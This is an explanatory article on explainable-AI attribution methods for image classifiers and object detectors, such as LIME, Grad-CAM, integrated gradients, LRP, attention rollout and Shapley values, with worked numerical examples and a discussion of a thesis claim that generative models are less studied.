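# Explainable AI for image classifiers and object detectors, and why it has been used less on generative models

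## What an explanation method needs from a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a trained AI model gave a particular output. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. But a deep neural network consists of millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and reading them one by one doesn't reveal why it gave a particular output. Most XAI methods for images only mark the parts of a picture that raised or lowered the model's score for some label. Researchers call the marked picture a heatmap or a saliency map.

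In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's image classifier Inception a picture of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. Its three highest scores were 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. Their explanation method, LIME, picked out the patches of the picture that counted in favour of each label and greyed out the rest. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which electric and acoustic guitars have in common, so the classifier's mistake was understandable.

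LIME's purpose here was to identify which parts of the picture the number 0.32 depended on. Not every kind of model produces such a number.

### Kinds of model

A discriminative model assigns labels, scores or boxes to an input. A generative model produces new content, such as text or an image. The discussion below covers six kinds of model, two discriminative and four generative.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Single numbers ready to explain |
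|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | An image | One score per class | The score of any class |
| Object detector | An image | Boxes with labels | Scores for a box's label, none for the whole detection |
| Language model | Text | Text, one token after another | A probability for each possible next token |
| Vision-language model | Text and an image | Text, one token after another | A probability for each possible next token |
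| Diffusion image generator | Usually a text prompt | An image | None that comes with the picture |
| Instruction-based image editor | An image and a written instruction | A changed image | None that comes with the picture |

Classifiers are the simple case. Their scores usually sum to 1. In the guitar photograph, the three highest scores total 0.77, so the scores for all the other classes total 0.23.

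A detector's output has more parts than a classifier's. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate detection as a row of numbers: four for the corners of the box, then (in some detectors) an "objectness" score for whether the box holds any object, then one probability per class. The detector produces many candidates, often overlapping, and then discards all but a few. If someone hides part of the image and runs the detector again, the candidates change, and it is not obvious which new box corresponds to the old one.

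A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step is therefore much like classification with a very large number of classes. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 steps, and each depends on the tokens already written. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes an image as input.

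A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and none of them is a score for the image as a whole. An instruction-based image editor (most are also diffusion models) starts from an existing picture and an instruction such as "turn day into night".

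"Generative" and "multimodal" mean different things, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. A multimodal model handles more than one type of data. A text-only language model is therefore generative but not multimodal. CLIP is multimodal because it takes a text and an image, but it only returns a number for how well they match and does not generate either one. The term "foundation model" covers both generative and non-generative models, since it means a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for large pretrained vision models, includes three such models in one table: CLIP, Stable Diffusion, which makes images, and Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects.

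### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. In a linear regression each input has a coefficient, and in a decision tree the path from the root to a leaf is a series of plain conditions. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that this holds only while the model stays small, since a tree with too many branches is hard to read. They also describe a middle group of opaque networks with a readable part built in. One example is the concept bottleneck model, which first describes an image using named concepts, such as stripes, and then bases its decision on that description. They include chain-of-thought models in this group because the intermediate steps these models write out give the reader hints about how they work. Those hints may or may not be faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation fits what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

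LIME and most other methods for image classifiers are *post hoc*, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. This is a large practical advantage, because nobody has to give up an accurate model to get an explanation. But because the explanation is separate from the model, its faithfulness is a constant concern.

The guitar explanation is also *local*. It concerns one output for one picture, so it doesn't show that the classifier always relies on fretboards. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trust in a prediction from trust in a model, and they warn that an input feature can matter a great deal across the whole model but not at all in a given case, or the other way round. To help people judge the whole model, they propose showing them a small set of local explanations, chosen by an algorithm to cover the important features without repetition. Other *global* methods compute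 the importance of each feature over an entire dataset.

White-box methods need the model's weights, activations or gradients, while black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs. The term "black-box" is sometimes used more loosely. Petsiuk and colleagues mention two earlier methods for image classifiers whose developers call them black-box because they work on any differentiable classification network, although both need access to the network's weights and gradients. The stricter definition, which rules out any access to internal parameters, is more useful because it separates the methods an outsider can apply to a commercial model from those that an outsider can't. Petsiuk and colleagues say that black-box methods usually run more slowly but take less of a developer's time, since they work on different architectures without new code. "Black box" can also mean any model that people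 cannot understand from the inside, and a white-box method can explain a black box in that sense.

### The four choices behind an attribution

An attribution gives each part of the input a share of some number. For an input *x* divided into *d* units and a number *F(x)*, the attribution is a list of values *a*₁ to *a*_d, one for each unit. A heatmap is that list drawn over the picture. Computing an attribution requires choosing *F*, the units, a way to test how each unit affects *F*, and a way to reduce the results to one value per unit.

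This division of the problem is close to the one in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). *Explaining by Removing* showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME, all work by removing groups of features from the input, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, what model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The framework takes the features as given, but for an image somebody has to choose them, so the choice of input units should be listed separately. "Removal" also has to be widened to "probing" to include methods that use gradients and internal activations.

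**The target score** *F* has to be a single number. The guitar photograph had at least three candidates, and Ribeiro and colleagues explained each class separately. Someone asking why "electric" scored higher than "acoustic" might prefer to explain the difference between the two scores, 0.08, which could well depend on different patches than either score alone. Covert and colleagues list methods that instead explain the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the correct answer. Because the same picture and model can produce several different heatmaps, a heatmap without a stated target score is close to meaningless.

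Inception receives three colour values per pixel, but LIME explains its predictions in terms of superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It treats each superpixel as present or absent. For text it treats words the same way, even where the classifier works on some numerical encoding of them. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

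**The probe.** There are three main ways to find out how *F* depends on a unit:

- Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which *F* changes when a pixel value changes very slightly.
- Mask the unit and run the model again. Something has to fill the gap, and this stand-in for "nothing there" is the baseline. LIME uses grey for images; other methods use black, a blur, or a patch that a generative model has filled in.
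- Read the internal activations, the values that the network's intermediate layers compute on the way to the output.

Methods that use gradients or activations require white-box access, but masking does not. Covert and colleagues note that a gradient can be treated as an infinitely small perturbation. Gradients and masking still differ considerably in practice, because a gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the original picture, while masking measures how it responds when part of the picture is hidden.

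With *d* units there are 2^*d* ways to mask some and leave others. For 50 superpixels that is more than a thousand trillion, so every masking method has to use a sample or a shortcut. The simplest is to mask one unit at a time and record the drop in score, *F(x)* minus *F(x without unit i)*. This fails when two units carry the same information, because when either is hidden, the other keeps the score up, so both appear unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly found that a procedure of this type did badly in a test on decision trees, because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction. Their own method masks many units at once, at random, and fits a surrogate model (a simple linear formula that imitates the classifier near this picture), whose weights serve as the attribution. Other methods average the score over all the random maskings that left a unit visible, or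 compute the unit's Shapley value from game theory, which averages its contribution over every possible order of adding the units.

The guitar pictures simplify the explanation further. The linear formula is limited to ten patches, and the pictures show only those with positive weight. Any evidence against "electric guitar" was left out to make the pictures easier to read.

Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the three choices in their framework. Because the choices are independent of one another, anyone moving a method to a new kind of model can check them one at a time. Dividing a prompt into words and masking them is about as easy as doing the same with patches of a picture, but the target score is harder to carry over.

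### The claim about generative models

The claim examined here comes from *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Hull dated September 2025 and posted online in February 2026. The thesis adapts a LIME-like method to language models and image editors. Its introduction justifies this work with the claim that XAI methods "have been widely researched" for tasks such as image classification and object detection, while their use in "multimodal generative models", such as language models and diffusion-based image editing, "has not been explored as much".

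Dehghani supports this claim with citations and does not measure it. For image classifiers and object detectors, Dehghani cites LIME and Grad-CAM, a 2017 method that builds heatmaps from gradients and activations. These are good evidence for image classification but little evidence for object detection, since Petsiuk and colleagues argued in 2020 that such methods could not be applied directly to detectors. For generative models, Dehghani cites the GPT-4 technical report and the paper that introduced BLIP-2, a vision-language model. Both present models and do not review explanation research.

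*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), the remaining citation, is relevant. It states that interpretability methods at the time were generally designed for "task-specific models", and that the wide range of tasks and unexpected abilities of foundation models created new difficulties. But it was published four years before the thesis, a long time in this field. It also contrasts task-specific models with foundation models, which is a different distinction from the one between discriminative and generative models. CLIP, for example, is a foundation model but not a generative one.

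The claim's wording is also a problem because it classes language models as "multimodal", although Dehghani elsewhere lists text-based and multimodal systems separately. A count of research on multimodal models would miss every study of a text-only language model. The thesis also reviews a fair amount of work on explaining language models and diffusion models, including several surveys, so the claim must be a comparison. Testing it would require figures for both sides.

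Petsiuk and colleagues made a similar complaint about object detectors in 2020, when they called saliency maps for detectors "relatively underexplored" and said that earlier work had concentrated on image classification. They too were introducing a method to fill the gap (D-RISE, which masks random parts of the image). Five years later, detectors counted as well researched. Such complaints probably arise partly because researchers introducing a new method have every reason to find the area neglected. Petsiuk and colleagues also gave a technical reason. Existing methods "can only explain a scalar value", and a detector has no single value that covers both the box and its label, so they had to construct one. Dehghani points to a similar difficulty with generative models, whose outputs are whole sentences or altered images rather than a choice between "cat" and "dog".

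## Heatmaps from gradients and internal activations

An image classifier already has a target score for every class, and that score is a differentiable function of the pixels. Anyone with white-box access can therefore compute the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, does this in one pass from the output back to the input. Most of the methods below use some kind of backward pass, but they differ in how far back they go and what they propagate.

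### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case of a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, *F(x)* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients:

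*w*ᵢ = ∂*F* / ∂*x*ᵢ

A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. The map has the same resolution as the image, and the method works with any architecture for which this gradient can be computed.

Their *F* was the class score before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In a companion experiment that generated pictures to maximise a class's score, they avoided the probability because it also rises when other classes' scores fall. In the guitar photograph, for example, the 0.32 for "electric guitar" could rise only because the score for "acoustic guitar" fell.

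Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the score function itself is to blame. They shifted a picture by an amount too small for a person to see. The classifier's label stayed correct all the way, yet the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture *n* times, compute the gradient map *M* for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

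SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ *M*(*x* + noiseₖ)

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues could judge the results only by eye, on 200 random pictures, because nobody knows what the correct map is. They concede that the scattered pixels may be central to the classifier's decision, in which case a smoother map would be easier to look at but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which add further noise to the map.

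Display settings can greatly change what a gradient heatmap shows. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless the colour scale is capped (Smilkov and colleagues used the 99th percentile). Showing only positive values can also hide the object. For example, a dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient for "ball".

### Saturation and integrated gradients

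Averaging over nearby pictures does not help much where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

*F(x)* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. *F* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give *x* no importance, even though *x* is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

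Integrated gradients, their alternative, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

With baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so its integral is ½. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives an attribution of 1.

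That equals *F*(2) − *F*(0) because integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Completeness can also be used to check the code, which approximates the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise adding steps if the total is further off.

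The difficulty with integrated gradients is choosing the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image, because its class scores are close to zero and it contains no objects. But a black pixel in the input then has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for every method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. If 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. An image of random noise also contains no objects, but using it as the baseline would give a different map. Completeness holds for both baselines, so it can't be used to choose between them.

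Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could not devise an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They prove that among path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. This result is weaker than it sounds because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such uniqueness proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example where a rival method based on Shapley values looks just as reasonable, and they call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". For *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit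 to *x*₁, since only *x*₁ limits the output along the line, while the Shapley method splits the credit equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes shares of the score backwards instead of derivatives. The output neuron starts with the whole target score as its "relevance". Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. One common rule for networks with ReLU layers counts only positive contributions:

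*R*ⱼ = Σᵢ [*x*ⱼ*w*⁺ⱼᵢ / Σⱼ′ *x*ⱼ′*w*⁺ⱼ′ᵢ] × *R*ᵢ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* in the lower layer, *w*⁺ⱼᵢ is its weight to neuron *i* in the layer above (or 0 if that weight is negative), and *R*ᵢ is the relevance of neuron *i*. Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.8 and receives weighted inputs of 3, 1 and −2 from three neurons below. Those neurons get relevance 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.8. Because relevance is preserved this way at every layer, the pixels' relevance values add up to the original score. This property, called conservation, plays the same role as completeness but doesn't require an explicit baseline image.

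Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heatmap at pixel resolution, but it depends heavily on the network's architecture. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), LRP applies a dedicated rule to each type of layer, so it can't be used on a network with a new type of layer until someone works out a rule for that layer.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on theoretical grounds. They built two small networks that give the same output for every input, yet LRP gave them different attributions. This is a defect if attributions are meant to show how the output depends on the input, but it may be desirable if they are meant to show how a particular network arrives at its output.

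### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Methods that trace a class score all the way back to the pixels often produce nearly the same map for every class, which makes the map a poor explanation of any one class's score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this for guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are almost indistinguishable. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) reports the same behaviour for integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and common versions of LRP, although Smilkov and colleagues had found SmoothGrad better at separating two objects in the pictures they examined.

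Class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, stops earlier on the way back. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. CAM works on networks that average each of the last feature maps *A*ᵏ into one number and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages:

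*F* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × average(*A*ᵏ)

Taking the weighted sum before the average gives a grid, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ, whose average is the class score. CAM uses this grid as its heatmap. A network that ends differently must be altered and retrained before CAM will work on it. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the classification error of VGG-16, a well-known convolutional network, from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent.

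Grad-CAM obtains the weights from gradients instead and leaves the network as it is. For each feature map it averages the gradients of the target score over the grid's *Z* cells. It then computes the weighted sum of the maps and keeps the positive part:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*F* / ∂*A*ᵏ (summed over all cells)

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

In a small example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, the gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, which average −0.25.

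| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The bottom right cell is active in map 1 but far more active in map 2, which counts against the class, so its negative total is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Like LIME's guitar pictures, the resulting heatmap doesn't show any evidence against the label.

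Averaging the gradients also discards information about position. The gradient of map 1 was 0.8 in the top left cell and 0.2 in the bottom left, but Grad-CAM uses 0.5 for both. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a variant called HiResCAM, intended to be more faithful, that multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example, the top left cell would score 3.2 instead of 2.

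Grad-CAM's main weakness is its low resolution. VGG-16's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so software has to stretch the heatmap to cover the picture. The result highlights the cat's region but doesn't show why the label was "tiger cat" and not some other cat. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, which brings out the stripes and pointed ears. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they drew boxes around the bright regions. The box for the top label was wrong for 56.5 per cent of pictures with Grad-CAM, 57.2 per cent with CAM and 61.1 per cent with plain gradients. This test measures how well the heatmaps locate objects, but a classifier may well rely on the background.

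Selvaraju and colleagues also note that *F* can be any differentiable output, such as a word of a caption, instead of a class score. They applied Grad-CAM to models that write captions and models that answer questions about pictures. A year later, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system. They explained the probability of each German token separately, and "und" got most of its attribution from "and". The papers that introduced two of the best-known methods for classifiers thus showed that the methods could also be applied to models that produce text, though explaining one word is still much like explaining one class.

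### What vision transformers changed

These methods date from a time when convolutional networks dominated image classification. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. It also adds one extra token for classification, whose final state determines the class scores. In each layer the tokens exchange information through self-attention. Every token has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Comparing the queries with the keys gives a table of attention weights *A*, and each token's output is a weighted average of the values *V*:

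*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*), *O* = *AV*

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Several such "heads" run in parallel in every layer. The weights in *A* look like a ready-made heatmap, because they show how strongly the classification token draws on each patch. But after a few layers each token already contains information from many others, so attention to a patch's token is no longer attention to that patch alone.

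Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the weights back to the input. It first averages the attention table over the heads. Each layer also has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and rollout represents this by mixing the averaged table *W* with the identity matrix *I*. Then it multiplies the layers together:

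*Â* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

rollout = *Â*_L × … × *Â*₂ × *Â*₁

Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to an output token and sums over all the paths. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank and recorded how the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared against gradients instead, both correlations were low (0.13 and 0.09). They warn that rollout needs an adjustment for models in which a token can only attend to earlier ones, as in most language models that generate text, because it would otherwise favour the first tokens of the input.

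Rollout has a more basic limitation, which Chefer and colleagues point out. Its formula contains only attention weights and no target score, so the map is the same for every class. The formula also leaves out the value vectors and all non-attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies rollout's mathematical properties, therefore treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the tokens' internal states evolve.

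Chefer and colleagues brought the target score back in. For every attention weight they compute a relevance *R*, using a version of LRP, and the gradient ∇*A* of the class score. They multiply the two, keep the positive values and average over the heads. The result replaces plain attention in the rollout product:

*Ā* = *I* + average over heads of (∇*A* × *R*)⁺

The row for the classification token then has one value per patch, which gives a 14 by 14 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image. This grid is no finer than the one Grad-CAM produces on VGG-16.

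Computing *R* in a transformer took extra work, partly because two large numbers of opposite sign can nearly cancel at a skip connection. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 1,000 to one branch and −999 to the other. The total is still 1, but the individual values are useless. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevance values to keep them within bounds.

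They then tested the methods on the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set by masking the most relevant pixels first and measuring a ViT's average accuracy, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0 per cent, rollout 20.1, Grad-CAM 34.1 and LRP with the positive-contribution rule 41.9. A partial form of LRP, which *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had used to rank attention heads and which doesn't trace relevance all the way back to the input, scored 19.6. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, where higher is better, their method scored 54.2 and rollout 53.1. Rollout did this well even though it doesn't take the class into account, probably because most ImageNet pictures have one main object and a map of that object is usually enough.

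Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, went back to LRP proper and worked out rules for the attention layer itself. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on ViTs and convolutional networks, sets these out in order. The output *O* is a product of *A* and *V*, and the difficulty with a product is that each factor can claim all of it. If 2 × 3 = 6 has relevance 1, proportional division would give 1 to the 2 and another 1 to the 3. AttnLRP gives each factor half, so the total stays at 1. The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the raw query–key scores *Z*:

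*R*(*Z*ᵢⱼ) = *Z*ᵢⱼ × [*R*(*A*ᵢⱼ) − *A*ᵢⱼ × Σₖ *R*(*A*ᵢₖ)]

A score gains relevance when its attention weight received more than its proportional share, because one softmax weight can grow only if others shrink. The softmax step need not preserve the total relevance. With two scores of 1, two weights of 0.5 and relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, the results are 0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero instead of one. The product rule is then applied again to divide the relevance of *Z* between queries and keys.

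Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, rescales activations by dividing them by their spread. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proved that multiplying gradients by inputs keeps only a fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the relevance at each such layer, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε of 0.00001, nearly all the relevance is lost. If the backward pass treats the divisor as a fixed number, the layer becomes linear and relevance is no longer lost. A transformer also needs separate information about where each token sits. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored this information and so violated conservation.

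LRP needs a new rule for each new component, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients, so the method no longer depends on a particular architecture.

### How the methods compare on current vision models

Grad-CAM still locates objects well for such an old method. *HiLRP* (2026) compared its own new method with 14 existing ones on ten architectures, using the pointing game, which measures how often the brightest point of the heatmap falls on the labelled object. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 and 1.00 on two convolutional networks. On two plain ViTs it scored 0.93 and 0.90, ahead of AttnLRP's 0.78 and 0.84. The other six models were hierarchical or hybrid transformers, which combine attention with other designs. Grad-CAM's scores on these ranged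 from 0.55 to 1.00, while AttnLRP scored at least 0.80 on all six. Grad-CAM did worse than a random point on EfficientViT, whose type of attention produces no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. Attention rollout is defined only for the plain ViTs, and classic LRP could not run on any of the modern networks.

Masking tests give a different ranking. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports scores for a small ViT when the most important regions were masked first, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order (0.480), while rollout scored 0.221. Grad-CAM's poor score may be partly due to the choice of layer. Chefer and colleagues had warned that only the classification token's final state feeds into the class scores, so the gradients for the patches' final states are all zero. They applied Grad-CAM to the last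 layer's attention weights instead, and it still did much worse than rollout.

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found a similar split in a hybrid model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. Grad-CAM's maps matched the wounds better on two measures, but rollout scored higher on a faithfulness test of 200 images (−0.069 against −0.116), a small but statistically significant difference. A heatmap can evidently highlight the right object without showing which pixels the output depended on.

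Rollout does worse than methods that have a target score. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet pictures one by one, in both orders, and used the difference between the two results to measure faithfulness. Rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, and AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, 0.37. The gap was wider on a two-class test with pictures from the VOC collection, where rollout scored 0.15 and LRP 0.40. BiCAM, the method that the paper proposes, scored highest in both tests, just as Chefer and colleagues' own method came first in theirs. The ranking of the older methods is probably more reliable than the lead of a paper's own method.

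Even that ranking can change with the dataset. Rollout's strong result came from a small ViT that classified defects in WM-811K, a collection of silicon wafer maps. The same study also tested the methods on 200 defective items from MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. There, attention from the final layer did worst, full rollout did only somewhat better, and RISE, a black-box method that masks random parts of the picture, beat both.

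## Heatmaps from masking parts of the image

Masking can produce a heatmap from a classifier's inputs and outputs alone. The methods below differ mainly in which parts they hide together and in how they turn the recorded scores into one value per part. (One of them, optimised masks, also needs gradients.)

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a photograph of a dog has three patches: A shows the head, B the body and C the lawn. The "dog" score depends on which patches are visible:

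| Visible patches | "Dog" score |
|---|---|
| None, or only C | 0.1 |
| B but not A, with or without C | 0.6 |
| A but not B, with or without C | 0.7 |
| A and B, with or without C | 0.9 |

Revealing C never changes the score. A and B carry overlapping evidence, since each raises the score a lot on its own but less when the other is already visible. Revealing the whole image raises the score by 0.8.

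### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Low values on the resulting map mark the important regions. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

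Occlusion can also correct a guess, based on internal activations, about which part of an image matters most to the classifier. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the class score most.

In the three-patch example, hiding A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, hiding B lowers it to 0.7, and hiding C changes nothing. The attributions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. They sum to 0.5, although the score rose by 0.8. The missing 0.3 comes from evidence that A and B share, which hiding only one of them does not remove.

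### LIME

LIME instead greys out many randomly chosen superpixels at once. The linear formula *g* that it fits to the scores has this form:

*g(z)* = *b* + *a*₁*z*₁ + … + *a*_d*z*_d

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if region *i* is visible and 0 if not, and the coefficients *a*ᵢ are the attributions. The fit minimises the squared error over all the masked pictures, but each picture's error counts in proportion to a weight:

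weight = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

*D* is the distance between the masked picture and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as more of the picture is masked. This weighting makes the explanation local.

With three patches there are only eight possible masks. If all eight count equally, the coefficient of A is the average score with A visible minus the average score without it, or 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. B gets 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 and C gets 0. The formula's constant *b* is 0.175, so it predicts 0.975 for the whole picture instead of 0.9, because a sum cannot represent the overlap between A and B. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly even close to the original picture, and suggest measuring the error on the masked samples and showing it to the user.

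These numbers depend on LIME's proximity weights, a technical setting that determines how LIME treats shared evidence. If each hidden patch divided a picture's weight by three, A would get 0.375 and B 0.275. If the weight fell much faster, the coefficients would approach occlusion's 0.3 and 0.2.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result is encouraging, but LIME could reveal this flaw because snow appears in particular patches of a picture. It would have helped the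 participants much less with the sepia-toned "retro" photographs, where the tone covers the whole picture.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A Shapley value is a patch's average effect over every order in which someone could reveal the patches. If A comes before B, it raises the score by 0.6; if it comes after B, it raises the score by 0.3. Each case covers half of the orders, so A gets 0.45. B's two effects are 0.5 and 0.2, so it gets 0.35, and C gets 0. These values sum to exactly 0.8. In general,

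*a*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*F*(*S* and *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

*S* runs over every set of patches that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of patches in the set, and *F*(*S*) is the score when only those patches are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, LRP and four other methods all explain a prediction with a linear formula of the same form as *g*. They call their own version SHAP, and they proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

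- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's actual score. This is the completeness property of integrated gradients under another name.
- Missingness: a unit that is absent from the original input gets an attribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its attribution does not fall.

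*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this proof leaves open how to define the scores *F*(*S*). For pictures, that includes the choice of baseline. Suppose a blur leaves enough of the dog's outline to give a score of 0.3 whenever A and B are both hidden, with or without C, and the other scores stay the same. The Shapley values become 0.35, 0.25 and 0, which also satisfy the three conditions.

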